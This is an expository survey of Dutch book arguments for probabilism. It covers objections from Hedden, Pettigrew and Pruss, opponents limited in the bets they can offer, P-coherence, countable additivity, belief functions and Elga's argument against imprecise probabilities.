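This fair price equals the agent's credence in A only if its credences in A and not-A add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the standard argument uses 1 − c(A) in place of c(not A), so the difference does not appear there. In Pettigrew's example, Cináed has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.2 that it won't. Ramsey's Thesis requires him to sell for £65 a bet that pays £100 if it rains. By Hedden's calculation, the sale is worth 0.6 × (−35) + 0.2 × 65 = −8 pounds to him, so he should refuse. It would be circular to reply that Cináed's two credences ought to add up to 1, because that is one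 of the rules the Dutch book argument is supposed to establish. Hedden also thinks someone could break this rule on principle. In intuitionistic logic, for example, "A or not A" is not always true, so an intuitionist might have credences in A and not-A that add up to less than 1.

Hedden then gives credences that break the laws of probability but lead to no Dutch book. In the example, exactly one of a, b and c will occur.

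| Event | Credence in it | Credence in its opposite | Fair price |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| "a or b" | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| "a or c" | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| "a, b or c" | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

The agent has a credence of only 0.9 in something certain, and its credence in "a or b" is more than the sum of its credences in a and b. But it has positive credence in every event that includes a and zero credence in every event that excludes a. So if a bet loses money when a occurs, the agent gives no weight to its gains in other outcomes and refuses it. Every set of bets the agent accepts at least breaks even if a occurs, so none of them is a Dutch book.

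Most credences of this kind can be exploited. Wroński and Godziszewski (2017), in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, prove exactly when the fair prices form a probability function. In one of their examples, an agent has a credence of 1/3 in each of three outcomes and 1/2 in each pair. Its fair price for a bet on each single outcome is 0.40, so an opponent can sell it all three bets for 1.20 and make a profit of 0.20. Exploitability does not depend on how far the credences are from a probability function. If an agent has credences of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.601 in the three outcomes, and one minus those numbers in their negations, its credences are very close to a probability function, but it can still lose 0.001 for certain.

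The results also depend on which gambles one considers. Wroński and Godziszewski consider only bets on events at fair prices, and conclude that negative credences do not in themselves lead to a Dutch book. For example, an agent with a credence of −1/3 in an event and −5/3 in its opposite has an ordinary fair price of 1/6 for a bet on the event. Hedden allows any gamble and reaches the opposite conclusion. The same agent would accept a gamble that loses 1 if the event occurs and 2 if it doesn't, because multiplying the losses by the negative credences gives an expected gain of 11/3.

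### Pettigrew's replies

Pettigrew first suggests that an agent may follow either Ramsey's Thesis or expected utility, since each gives the better answer in some cases. Someone with a credence of 0.99 in a claim and 0.99 in its negation should not risk £98 to win £2, as Ramsey's Thesis would require. But suppose Dima and Esther both have zero credence that it will stay dry, while Dima has a credence of 0.01 in rain and Esther 0.99. For a bet that pays £100 if it rains, expected utility gives them both a fair price of £100, yet it seems reasonable for Dima to refuse to pay £99. If both rules are permissible, Hedden's agent is permitted, though not required, to accept a Dutch book, and Pettigrew thinks this is enough to make its credences irrational.

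His other reply accepts Hedden's rule and gives the agent a choice between two options.

| | a | b | c | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 78 | 77 | 77 | 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6 |
| Option B | 74 | 74 | 75 | 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2 |

The calculation groups outcomes that have the same payoff. The agent chooses B although A pays more in every outcome, so it makes a dominated choice despite avoiding every Dutch book. Pettigrew argues that a Dutch book is bad only because accepting it is worse in every outcome than refusing it, so immunity to Dutch books should not reassure this agent.

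Whether an opponent can profit from the mistake depends on how the agent evaluates a trade. Suppose the agent holds A and someone offers B in exchange. If it compares its total holdings before and after, it accepts and loses at least 2 in every outcome. If it considers only the change, which is −4, −3 or −2, it calculates an expected utility of 0.7 × (−4) = −2.8 and refuses. The agent gives different answers to two descriptions of the same exchange, which is the fault that Armendt thought Dutch books reveal.

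Pettigrew proves that an expected-utility maximiser always ranks a dominated option below the one that dominates it exactly when its credences are a probability function multiplied by a fixed number M, above 0 and at most 1. This nearly restores the usual conclusion that credences should be probabilities, but an agent with M = 0.9 makes the same choices as one with M = 1, because M scales every expected utility equally. To rule out values below 1, Pettigrew relies on Ramsey's Thesis for cases like Dima's, where the agent has no credence in the opposite event. Someone who rejects that thesis altogether can accept the theorem and still deny that M must be 1.

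Maximising expected utility can also require conflicting choices when credences do not add up. Suppose Cináed now has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, but 0.2 in each of "rain with wind" and "rain without wind", and 0.3 in each of the two dry possibilities. He must buy a bet either on rain or against it. Each bet costs £4 and pays £10 if it wins. If he considers only rain and no rain, the bet on rain has an expected profit of £2 and the bet against it has an expected profit of zero. If he considers all four possibilities, these values are reversed. Pettigrew thinks this favours treating expected utility as a rule about what is permissible. Hedden instead attributes the conflict to the credences, so he can criticise many such credences without appealing to a loss.

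### Pruss's level sets

Pruss (2021), in *Avoiding Dutch Books despite inconsistent credences*, changes the way the agent calculates expected values. For a gamble f that never pays less than zero, the value is

V(f) = ∫₀^∞ c(f > y) dy,

where c(f > y) is the credence that f pays more than y. With finitely many payoffs, one starts from the lowest and adds each step up to the next payoff, multiplied by the credence that the gamble pays more than the level below that step. For gambles that can lose, one adds a constant to remove the negative payoffs and subtracts it at the end.

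Suppose the agent has credences of 0.30 in a, 0.30 in b and 0.50 in "a or b", and a gamble pays 2 on a, 1 on b and nothing on c. The agent values the first unit, which the gamble pays on either a or b, at 0.50, and the second, which it pays only on a, at 0.30. The gamble is therefore worth 0.80 to the agent.

The credences need not be additive. In *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, Pruss gives three conditions: the impossible has credence 0, the certain has credence 1, and an event never has less credence than another event that guarantees it. Under these conditions, a gamble that pays more than another in every outcome has a higher value, so the agent avoids the mistake that Pettigrew found in Hedden's example. *Weakly Consistent Extensions of Lower Previsions* uses the same formula under its usual mathematical name, the Choquet integral.

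The agent will buy a bet on a for 0.29, because it values the bet at 0.30. Someone then offers it a bet on b, also for 0.29. The two bets together pay 1 on "a or b", so they are worth 0.50 to the agent but cost 0.58, and it declines. In general, an agent that starts with nothing and accepts only trades that do not lower the value of its total holdings cannot accept a Dutch book, because the value of its holdings never falls below zero and a sure loss has negative value.

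The protection depends on the agent counting its earlier bets when it judges a new one. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails. Someone offers it a bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 2 on tails, then the same bet with heads and tails swapped. Each bet on its own is worth −2 + 3 × 0.75 = 0.25. An agent that judges each bet separately takes both and loses 1 for certain, while an agent that counts its earlier bets takes only one. A commenter on Pruss (2019) replied to a similar case that being willing to take either bet seems unreasonable, even if no Dutch book results.

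Pruss (2020), in *A problem for Level Set Integrals*, found a different weakness. An agent has a credence of 1/4 in heads, 1/4 in tails and 1 in "heads or tails". It first chooses between $1 for certain and $3 if the coin lands heads, and takes the dollar because the bet is worth only $0.75 to it. For the same reason, it then chooses another certain $1 over $3 on tails, even if it takes the first dollar into account. It ends up with $2, although the two rejected bets together would have paid $3 whichever way the coin landed.

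Pruss replies that an agent that knows both choices are coming can compare whole plans and pick the one worth $3. He compares this to a chess player who gives up a knight to take a rook on the next move. An agent with probabilistic credences does not need this foresight, as long as later offers do not depend on its earlier choices. The commenter on this post thought the difference counted against Pruss's method, because the method is mainly of interest as a test of whether credences must be probabilities.

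### A Dutch book as evidence about beliefs

Christensen (1996), in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, argues that the danger of losing money does not explain what is wrong with incoherent beliefs. Few people meet bookmakers who know their credences and can force them to bet, and even a real financial danger would not show that their beliefs were defective. Ramsey and de Finetti connected beliefs to betting losses by defining degrees of belief in terms of betting preferences. Christensen rejects this definition. In his view, an agent with beliefs but no preferences would still have defective beliefs if it thought a more likely than "a or b".

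For Christensen, a credence of 2/3 "sanctions as fair" a bet at 2:1 odds, meaning that the credence justifies judging the bet fair, other things being equal. It does not oblige the agent to bet, since the agent may dislike risk. He argues that if someone can work out how to exploit a set of odds for a sure profit without knowing anything about the world, something is wrong with those odds, and so with the beliefs that sanction all of them. He offers this as intuitive support for the laws of probability, not as a proof.

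This answers the complaint that Dutch books are rare, but Hedden's objection remains. If a credence were defined as a betting price, the two could never differ and the objection would fail. Without that definition, one has to explain why a credence of 0.7 in a proposition justifies a betting price of 0.70 when the agent has no credence in its negation. Christensen thinks people can see the connection between credences and odds without knowing any probability theory. Pettigrew suggests that such intuitions may come from dealing with people who become less confident in a claim as they become more confident in its negation. If so, the intuitions are weakest in the cases Hedden describes.

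The argument in *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* has a similar gap. Schwarz imagines a person who has the same credences as the agent but cares only about the money from the transaction at hand. If that person accepts a Dutch book, he argues, the credences must be at fault, because there is nothing wrong with wanting more money. But such a person accepts no Dutch book if they have the credences in Hedden's table and maximise expected utility.

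### Prices without credences

Walley's framework avoids this dispute because its conditions apply to the gambles an agent accepts, however it came to accept them. For the same reason, satisfying the conditions shows less about what the agent believes. The agent in Hedden's table has a credence of only 0.7 in *a*, but its fair prices form a probability function that gives *a* probability 1. Those prices satisfy both of Walley's conditions, as well as de Finetti's. The conditions can't be tested on Christensen's agent without preferences, because it has no prices.

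Pruss's method, by contrast, can produce the gap between the two conditions. Suppose the agent also has credences of 0.40 in c and 0.70 in each of "a or c" and "b or c". If it considers each bet on its own, its buying price is its credence in the event, so it buys "a or b" at 0.50 and sells it at 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. As in the running example, probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 are compatible with all its prices, so it avoids sure loss even if it ignores its earlier bets, but it underprices "a or b". If it counts earlier bets, it has a principled reason to refuse the pair at 0.60, but it must give up the package principle, because its price for b is 0.30 when it holds nothing and 0.20 once it holds the bet on a.

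The agent with credences of 1/4 in heads and 1/4 in tails, by contrast, has coherent buying prices. Each price is the lowest expected payoff of its bet over all probabilities of heads from 1/4 to 3/4. *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions* (2017) likewise derives a type of non-additive belief from buying prices. If a credence is just a buying price, 1/4 and 1/4 may express caution rather than a mistake. The agent can still miss the extra dollar, so coherence does not guarantee that a series of separate choices will turn out well.

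### Whether less exploitable credences guide action better

Real agents are unlikely to satisfy the laws of probability perfectly, but Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that getting closer to them helps. An agent whose credences break the laws can always move them towards a probability function in a way that makes them more accurate whatever happens and also reduces the agent's exposure to sure loss. De Bona and Staffel (2021) extend the idea to learning, and argue that such an agent should avoid plans for updating its credences that increase its possible sure loss.

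In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek (2022) accepts that exploitability signals a defect but denies that it measures how well credences guide action. In his main example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. His credence in heads is 0.2, but so is his credence in tails. If he sells a bet on each for 0.20, he receives 0.40 and must pay out 1 however the coin lands, a loss of 0.60, or 0.30 per unit staked. The nearest probability function gives 0.5 to each side, and adopting it removes the sure loss.

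| | Heads | Tails | Expected payoff, given the coin's real chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

With a credence of 0.2 in heads, he chooses G, the better option. Changing that credence to 0.5 makes him immune to Dutch books but leads him to choose F, the worse option. Credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.794 in tails are still slightly exploitable, but their expected results, given the real chances, are at least as good as those of 0.5 and 0.5 in every choice between two options that depend on the coin.

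Staffel could accept much of this. She recommends moving to the nearest probability function only when the agent has no other information, but Joshua knows the chances. Konek disagrees with her measure of practical value. He would instead measure how far the actions that a credence recommends fall short of the best available, averaged over many possible decisions. On this measure too, for any credences that break the laws of probability, some probability function is guaranteed to do better. A small move towards a probability function can also be guaranteed to improve both the accuracy of the credences and how well they guide action, but only if the agent's measures of the two are similar enough. Konek proves this for one event and its opposite, and he does not fully defend the assumption that the measures are similar enough.

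Konek's measure also relies on a rule for turning credences into choices. It evaluates each credence separately, so Joshua's 0.2 in heads counts as 0.8 against heads, which favors G, while his 0.2 in tails favors F. Under Hedden's rule, he would use both credences at once. F would be worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.4 and G would be worth 0.2 × (−1) + 0.2 × 6 = 1.0, so he would choose F from the start, and changing his credences to 0.5 and 0.5 would not change his choice.

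## Which bets the opponent may offer

Whether an agent can be made to lose for certain also depends on which bets its opponent can offer. In the tests so far, the opponent could combine any finite number of bets. If the opponent can combine only a few, the agent may avoid a sure loss merely because the losing combination can't be offered.

This gap differs from the one between avoiding sure loss and coherence. The agent in the running example, which underprices "a or b", avoids sure loss against every opponent. But an agent that relies on limits to what its opponent may offer has accepted bets that together guarantee a loss. It must lower a buying price to remove the danger, whereas the agent in the running example could become coherent by raising one.

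### Limits on the number of bets

Suppose A, B and C are claims, each either true or false. An agent will pay 0.80 for each of the bets "A and B differ", "B and C differ" and "A and C differ". Each bet pays 1 if one of its two claims is true and the other is false. At least two of the three claims must have the same truth value, so the bets can't all win.

| | Winning bets | Return on all three | Agent's gain after paying 2.40 |
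|---|---|---|---|
| All three claims agree | None | 0 | −2.40 |
| A differs from B and C | "A and B", "A and C" | 2 | −0.40 |
| B differs from A and C | "A and B", "B and C" | 2 | −0.40 |
| C differs from A and B | "B and C", "A and C" | 2 | −0.40 |

An opponent that can sell all three bets makes at least 0.40 whatever happens. An opponent that can sell only two of them has no sure profit, because any two can win together, and the agent then gains 0.20 on each unit. This is still true if the opponent can also buy those two bets at 0.80. Both can win, both can lose, or either can win alone, so whatever mix the opponent buys and sells, the agent comes out ahead in some outcome.

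The limit of 2 on the total return follows from a general rule. *Logical Bell Inequalities* (2012) derives it for N claims that cannot all be true. At least one must be false, so their probabilities of being false add up to at least 1, which means their probabilities of being true add up to at most N − 1. *Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics* (2020) extends the rule to claims of which at most K can be true together, whose probabilities add up to at most K. Here K is 2 and the prices add up to 2.40, so the agent loses at least 0.40.

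The number of bets needed to guarantee a loss can be arbitrarily large. Suppose exactly one of 100 lottery tickets will win, and an agent will pay 0.995 for each bet that returns 1 if a particular ticket loses. All 100 bets cost 99.50 and return 99. An opponent that can sell only 99 of them has no sure profit, since all 99 bets pay out if the remaining ticket wins the lottery. Pelessoni and Vicig point out that if the opponent can trade only one bet at a time, the test requires only that each price lie between the gamble's lowest and highest payoffs.

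In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) works out when an agent is immune to limited opponents, as part of a proposal for measuring how well language models understand what they say. The opponent, which he calls a trader, may buy or sell at the agent's single price for each proposition, but can trade at most one unit in total, across at most k propositions. He proves that an agent is immune to such traders exactly when its prices are locally consistent, meaning that the prices within each group of propositions the trader may combine fit some probability function, though different groups may need different functions.

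The theorem also gives the size of the trader's guaranteed profit. Each group of bets has a probability function that comes closest to its prices, where closeness is judged by the largest gap on any one proposition. The trader's best guaranteed profit is this gap for the group where it is largest. In the three-claim example, every pair has a gap of zero. For all three bets together, the closest function gives each claim a probability of 2/3, which leaves a gap of 0.8 − 2/3, or about 0.133. The trader makes this profit by selling a third of a unit of each bet, which yields a third of 0.40.

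The proof applies de Finetti's theorem to one group at a time. The payoff from a package of bets on a few propositions depends only on which of those propositions are true, so the prices of other bets don't affect it.

A probability function can match the prices of two of the bets. Suppose a fair coin decides whether B is true, and A and C each differ from B with probability 0.8, independently of each other. This fits the prices for "A and B differ" and "B and C differ". But A and C differ only if exactly one of these two bets loses. Each loses with probability 0.2, so the probability that A and C differ is at most 0.4, even without independence. The first two prices therefore commit the agent to selling the third bet at any price above 0.40, although it is willing to buy that bet for up to 0.80.

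Dragonevskiy's traders can combine only a limited number of propositions, and their packages must also match inference rules from a chosen list. For example, a pair may consist of a claim and its negation, and a triple may follow the rule for conjunctions or for transitivity. A trader who can combine three propositions will find the loss in the example only if the list includes a suitable rule, such as "A and C agree if both differ from B". Immunity to these traders can therefore depend on which rules are on the list.

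A limited test is more practical for a computer to carry out. With 100 propositions, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and each triple has at most eight combinations of truth values. A full check may have to consider 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. For any fixed k, Dragonevskiy's test takes polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of propositions. The full test is NP-complete, so no method can complete it in polynomial time in every case unless P = NP. Dragonevskiy concludes that any agent with bounded computing power, human or machine, can be consistent only up to some level.

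An agent that also prices packages is easier to exploit for an opponent limited in the number of transactions it can make. Suppose the agent will pay 1.60 for a single ticket that pays the combined payout of "A and B differ" and "B and C differ". An opponent can then sell it the ticket and the third bet for 2.40 in two transactions. The agent can prevent this by paying no more than 1.20 for the ticket. But it would still pay 1.60 for the two bets separately, so it underprices the ticket, as the agent in the running example underprices "a or b". This incoherence protects the agent from an opponent limited to two transactions, but one that can make three still profits.

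Walley's argument from commitments does not involve an opponent, so it applies to the three bets even if nobody can sell the agent all of them. Limiting which bets an opponent may offer weakens only the argument that the agent should fear losing money.

### Losses that are hard to recognise

Another approach limits what the agent must recognise. In *Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality* (2017), Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues consider gambles whose payoffs are polynomials in unknown real numbers. One of their examples pays

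4x⁴ + 4x³y − 3x²y² + 5y⁴.

An agent should accept a gamble that pays 4x⁴ + 4x³y − 3x²y² + 5y⁴ whatever it believes about x and y, because the payoff equals (2x² − 2y² + xy)² + (y² + 2xy)² and so is never negative. This is not obvious from the first formula, and deciding whether a polynomial can be negative is NP-hard in general. One proposal therefore requires an agent to accept a gamble on these grounds only if the agent can efficiently verify that the gamble never loses, for instance by writing the payoff as a sum of squares.

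The weaker requirement can leave a sure loss undetected. Theodore Motzkin's polynomial, x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1, is never negative, because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, x²y². A gamble that pays −0.01 minus this polynomial therefore loses at least 0.01 for all values of x and y. But the polynomial is not a sum of squares, and adding a constant does not make it one. An agent that can verify only sums of squares may accept the gamble and still pass its own test, because adding sums of squares to any multiple of the gamble never produces a constant loss.

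In *Computational Complexity and the Nature of Quantum Mechanics (Extended version)*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019) call an agent P-coherent if it passes a polynomial-time test for sure loss. They prove that a P-coherent agent can accept a gamble that always loses, provided that the test cannot establish the loss. What the agent accepts is then compatible only with functions that give some events negative probabilities. They argue that quantum theory is a theory of P-coherence, and that its paradoxes come from judging it by the ordinary standard of coherence.

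The inferences from P-coherence are also weaker. The buying prices it implies are never higher than those from the ordinary natural extension, and its selling prices are never lower. The calculation is feasible, however. *Bernstein's socks and polynomial-time provable coherence* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2019) uses a different way to verify that a polynomial is never negative, which reduces the test to a linear program.

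Unlike Dragonevskiy's limit, this one does not restrict the opponent's packages. An opponent who has more computing power, or who has read Motzkin's proof, can sell the agent the losing gamble in a single transaction.

### Infinitely many bets

De Finetti's opponent can combine any finite number of bets, but not infinitely many. Suppose someone has picked a natural number and, for each natural number, an agent's fair price is 0 for a bet that pays 1 if that number was picked. The agent must then give away any of these bets on request. If the opponent takes a million of them, the agent loses only if one of them pays out, so the loss is not sure. But if the opponent takes all of them, exactly one pays out, and the agent loses 1 whatever the number is.

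This happens even if the agent won't trade at exactly 0, as long as it sells at every price above 0. The opponent can pay 0.005 for the bet on 1, 0.0025 for the bet on 2, and half as much for each bet after that. The payments add up to 0.01, so the agent loses 0.99.

The agent's prices fit a finitely additive probability function that gives every finite set of natural numbers a probability of 0 and the set of all natural numbers a probability of 1. Countable additivity, which most textbooks include among the laws of probability, rules this out because the probabilities of the individual numbers would have to add up to 1, but they add up to 0. As Wheeler presents de Finetti's argument, the opponent can combine only finitely many bets, so the argument establishes only finite additivity.

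An opponent that can combine infinitely many bets can exploit any failure of countable additivity. Suppose an agent's price for a bet that one of a sequence of infinitely many mutually exclusive events will occur is higher than the sum of its prices for bets on the separate events. The opponent sells the agent the single bet and buys all the separate ones from it. The payouts cancel, and the agent loses the difference in price. If the separate prices instead add up to more than the single price, they already break the rules for finite combinations.

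This argument for countable additivity is weaker than it may seem. The package principle lets one add accepted bets together one at a time, which yields every finite combination but no infinite one, so using infinite packages requires a further assumption.

That assumption also needs a limit, because unrestricted infinite packages can exploit even countably additive prices. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and set aside the zero-probability case in which it never does. The opponent offers an even-odds bet on heads for each toss, with stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each bet is void if the coin has already landed tails. Every bet is fair, so an agent with fair prices accepts it, but the agent loses 1 overall no matter when tails comes. If the first tails comes on the fourth toss, for example, the agent wins 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and then loses 8.

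One way to exclude this case is to require the agent's running total to stay within fixed bounds as the bets are added in order. The total can grow without limit in the coin example (1, 3, 7, 15 and so on), but it is always 0 or −1 in the natural numbers example. Under this restriction, countably additive prices cannot produce a sure loss, because each finite part of the package has an expected value of zero and, when the totals stay within bounds, so does the whole package. Prices that are only finitely additive can still produce one. The argument for countable additivity therefore depends on permitting only these infinite packages.

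### Direction and settlement

Two-sided prices remove the difference between avoiding sure loss and coherence, but they lead to ordinary probabilities only if each bet pays whenever its event occurs. Corsi, Flaminio and Hosni (2023), in *A logico-geometric comparison of coherence for non-additive uncertainty measures*, compare betting set-ups that differ in the direction of trade and in how bets pay out. De Finetti's two-sided bets correspond to additive probabilities, and Walley's one-sided bets to lower probabilities. Jean-Yves Jaffray's bets are also two-sided, but each pays only if the available information establishes that its event occurred.

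Suppose an agent sets a price of 0.20 on a bet that it rained last night on a remote island and 0.40 on a bet that it did not, and must buy or sell either bet at its price. If one of the bets is certain to pay, an opponent can buy both for 0.60 and collect 1, so the agent loses 0.40. Under Jaffray's rule, neither bet pays if the weather records are missing, and the agent keeps the 0.60. If the opponent instead sells both bets to the agent, the agent gains 0.40 as long as the records exist. Under this rule, neither trade guarantees the agent a loss, even though the prices add up to less than 1.

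Prices of this kind form a belief function, which divides a total weight of 1 among sets of outcomes. The belief in an event is the total weight of the sets that lie wholly within it. In the example, "rain" has a weight of 0.2, "no rain" has 0.4, and the set containing both has the remaining 0.4. De Finetti's theorem justifies these prices if one treats each possible state of the information as an outcome. The weights are then ordinary probabilities that the information will establish rain, establish no rain, or establish neither. The price of a bet on an event is the probability that the information will establish that event.

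Lower probabilities are the coherent buying prices for bets on events. Every belief function is a lower probability, but Corsi and colleagues show that every lower probability is a belief function only when there are just two possible outcomes. In an example adapted from theirs, exactly one of a, b and c will occur. An agent's buying price is 0.50 for each of "a or b", "a or c" and "b or c", and 0 for each single outcome. These prices are coherent because each is the lowest value given to the event by three probability functions, each of which divides its probability equally between a different pair of outcomes.

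The same numbers lead to a sure loss if the agent must both buy and sell bets under Jaffray's rule. The opponent sells the agent the three bets on pairs for 1.50 and gets the three bets on single outcomes from the agent for nothing.

| What the information establishes | Paid to the agent on pairs | Paid by the agent on single outcomes | Agent's gain after paying 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which outcome occurred | 2 | 1 | −0.50 |
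| Only that one of a particular two occurred | 1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | −1.50 |

If the agent had priced only the three pairs, its prices would have been safe under either set-up. A belief function with a weight of 0.25 on each single outcome and 0.25 on the set of all three gives each pair 0.50. Corsi and colleagues prove that, whenever there are at least three outcomes, the two standards permit exactly the same prices for some list of events, even though they differ when an agent prices every event. One may therefore be unable to tell from a safe list of prices which kind of uncertainty measure the agent is using.

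The match between one-sided bets and lower probabilities requires coherence, not just avoiding sure loss. According to Corsi and colleagues, avoiding sure loss rules out circular preferences between gambles, while coherence requires those preferences to be transitive.

The table shows which constraint each range of permitted bets supports. Bets on events pay whenever the event occurs, except in the row for Jaffray's rule.

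| Permitted bets | Constraint supported |
|---|---|
| One purchase at a time | No price exceeds the gamble's highest payoff |
| One purchase or sale at a time | Each price lies between the gamble's lowest and highest payoffs |
| Purchases and sales of up to k bets together | Each group of k prices fits a probability function, but different groups may need different ones |
| Any finite number of purchases | Avoiding sure loss: at least one probability function is compatible with all the prices |
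| Any finite number of purchases, compared with one further purchase | Coherence: prices for events fit a lower probability, though a violation need not cause a loss |
| Any finite number of purchases and sales | Probabilistic coherence: the prices fit one finitely additive probability function |
| Infinite sequences of purchases and sales, with running totals within fixed bounds | The prices fit one countably additive probability function |
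| Any finite number of purchases and sales under Jaffray's rule | The prices fit a belief function |

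## Whether a missed gain counts as a loss

The agent in the running example avoids sure loss, since its only fault is that its limit of 0.50 for "a or b" is too low. An exploitation argument could still count against it if "loss" included dominated choices. A dominated choice leaves the agent worse off in every outcome than another available option would, whether or not it loses money overall.

### Paying more for the same payoff

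Suppose a shop sells bets on a and on b for 0.30 each, and a bet on "a or b" for 0.55. The agent considers each bet separately and compares the shop's price with the most it will pay for that bet. It buys the bets on a and on b, which are within its limits, and refuses the bet on "a or b", which is priced 0.05 above its limit.

| | a occurs | b occurs | c occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets on a and b, bought for 0.60 | +0.40 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
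| Bet on "a or b", bought for 0.55 | +0.45 | +0.45 | −0.55 |
| Difference | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The agent gains 0.40 if a or b occurs, so it has not accepted a sure loss. But it is 0.05 worse off in every outcome than if it had bought the single bet. (If the shop charged 0.29 for each separate bet, to be strictly below the agent's limits, the difference would be 0.03.)

An opponent that sells the agent the separate bets for a total of 0.60 owes 1 if a or b occurs, so it could lose 0.40. To remove that risk, it has to buy the bet on "a or b" for 0.55 from someone else, since the agent has not agreed to sell that bet. The payouts then cancel, and the opponent makes 0.05 whatever happens.

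This profit is weak evidence against the agent, because a middleman can make the same kind of profit from people who have done nothing wrong. Alan Hájek's 2008 survey of Dutch book arguments gives the example of Jack and Jill, whose probabilities for rain are 0.3 and 0.4. A middleman can buy a $1 bet on rain from Jack for 30 cents, sell it to Jill for 40 cents and keep the difference. Jack and Jill disagree, but neither has made a mistake. Similarly, a coherent agent that values "a or b" at 0.60 may pay a middleman that much if it has never heard of the shop. The agent in the running example, however, knew about the cheaper bet and turned it down.

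According to Hájek, Patrick Maher distinguishes accepting a sure loss from choosing a dominated act, and thinks only the second is irrational. A sure loss is sometimes the best option available, as when the only alternative to losing a penny is a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. Maher's view agrees with Pettigrew's that a Dutch book is bad only because refusing it would be better.

The wider test appears to support coherence because every incoherent set of prices can lead to a dominated choice, but some coherent prices can too. If an agent's prices are incoherent but avoid sure loss, some combination of purchases it accepts leaves it worse off in every outcome than buying one further gamble at slightly above its stated limit for that gamble. Given a choice between the two, an agent that applies each price separately will take the combination.

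### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes two bets on a claim H, which might be that it will rain tomorrow.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | +15 |
| Bet B | +15 | −10 |
| Both bets | +5 | +5 |

Someone offers the agent bet A and then, as soon as it has decided, bet B. The agent knows in advance that it will get both offers. Its opinion about H does not change between them, and it values money linearly. Elga claims that no perfectly rational agent would refuse both bets, since accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. He does not claim that the agent must accept both, since an agent that is almost sure of H, for instance, may prefer to take only B.

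If the agent has a single probability p for H, bet A has an expected payoff of 15 − 25p and bet B has an expected payoff of 25p − 10. Bet A is worth taking when p is below 0.6, and bet B when p is above 0.4, so the agent always has reason to take at least one.

Elga then considers an agent whose probability for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, Mahtani (2016) calculates that the lowest expected payoff is −5 for bet A, when the probability of H is 0.8, and −7.5 for bet B, when it is 0.1. With these coherent buying prices, the agent is committed to taking A by itself only if someone pays it more than 5, and B only if someone pays it more than 7.5. If it judges each bet alone, it may refuse both and forgo a certain gain of 5, much as Bradley's cautious agent missed a certain gain by refusing bets on the colours in an urn.

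Elga concludes that perfectly rational agents have a single probability for every claim. He argues that no acceptable rule of choice forbids imprecise agents from refusing both bets while leaving them some freedom over each one. The rules that Walley and Isaac Levi proposed let the agent refuse both. A "midpoint rule" would treat the range from 0.1 to 0.8 as 0.45, but the agent would then have to value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, which is as precise as having a single probability. Another proposal is that the agent's range narrows to fit its actions, so that refusing A leaves it with a range from 0.6 to 0.8. Elga objects that people who were undecided about rain and chose to wear a poncho would have to become confident of rain without new evidence.

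He admits that he has no further argument for his main premise, that refusing both bets is irrational, and invites readers to imagine the case and agree. Levi would have disagreed, because he thought that requiring choices at different times to fit the same probability would impose "an excessive rigidity" on people's judgements.

In a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo relied on Elga's conclusion to set aside an argument that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action over another.

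### Whether any single choice is dominated

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that Elga's agent never faces a choice between taking both bets and refusing both. It first decides whether to take A. If it refuses, it then chooses between B and nothing, and B may lose 10. Neither refusal is worse in every outcome than accepting the bet on offer. The usual principle against dominated acts applies to one choice at a time, so it does not support Elga's premise.

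The same reply defends the incoherent agent. Suppose the shop first offers the bet on "a or b" for 0.55, withdraws it, and then offers the bets on a and b for 0.30 each. The agent refuses the first bet and buys the other two. None of the three decisions is dominated when the agent makes it, but the agent ends up 0.05 worse off in every outcome than if it had bought the first bet and stopped.

Teddy Seidenfeld, and separately Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, give a different reply to Elga. An agent that knows bet B is coming can predict its choice about B and take that into account when deciding about bet A. Such an agent might, for example, follow maximin, the rule of always choosing the option with the highest minimum expected payoff.

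| First decision | Minimum if it then accepts B | Minimum if it then refuses B | Second decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts A | 5 | −5 | Accepts B |
| Refuses A | −7.5 | 0 | Refuses B |

Accepting A therefore guarantees a gain of 5, while refusing it yields nothing, so the agent accepts A and then B. Elga concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that maximin escapes his argument, but notes that it has other drawbacks, such as sometimes requiring an agent to pay to avoid receiving relevant information.

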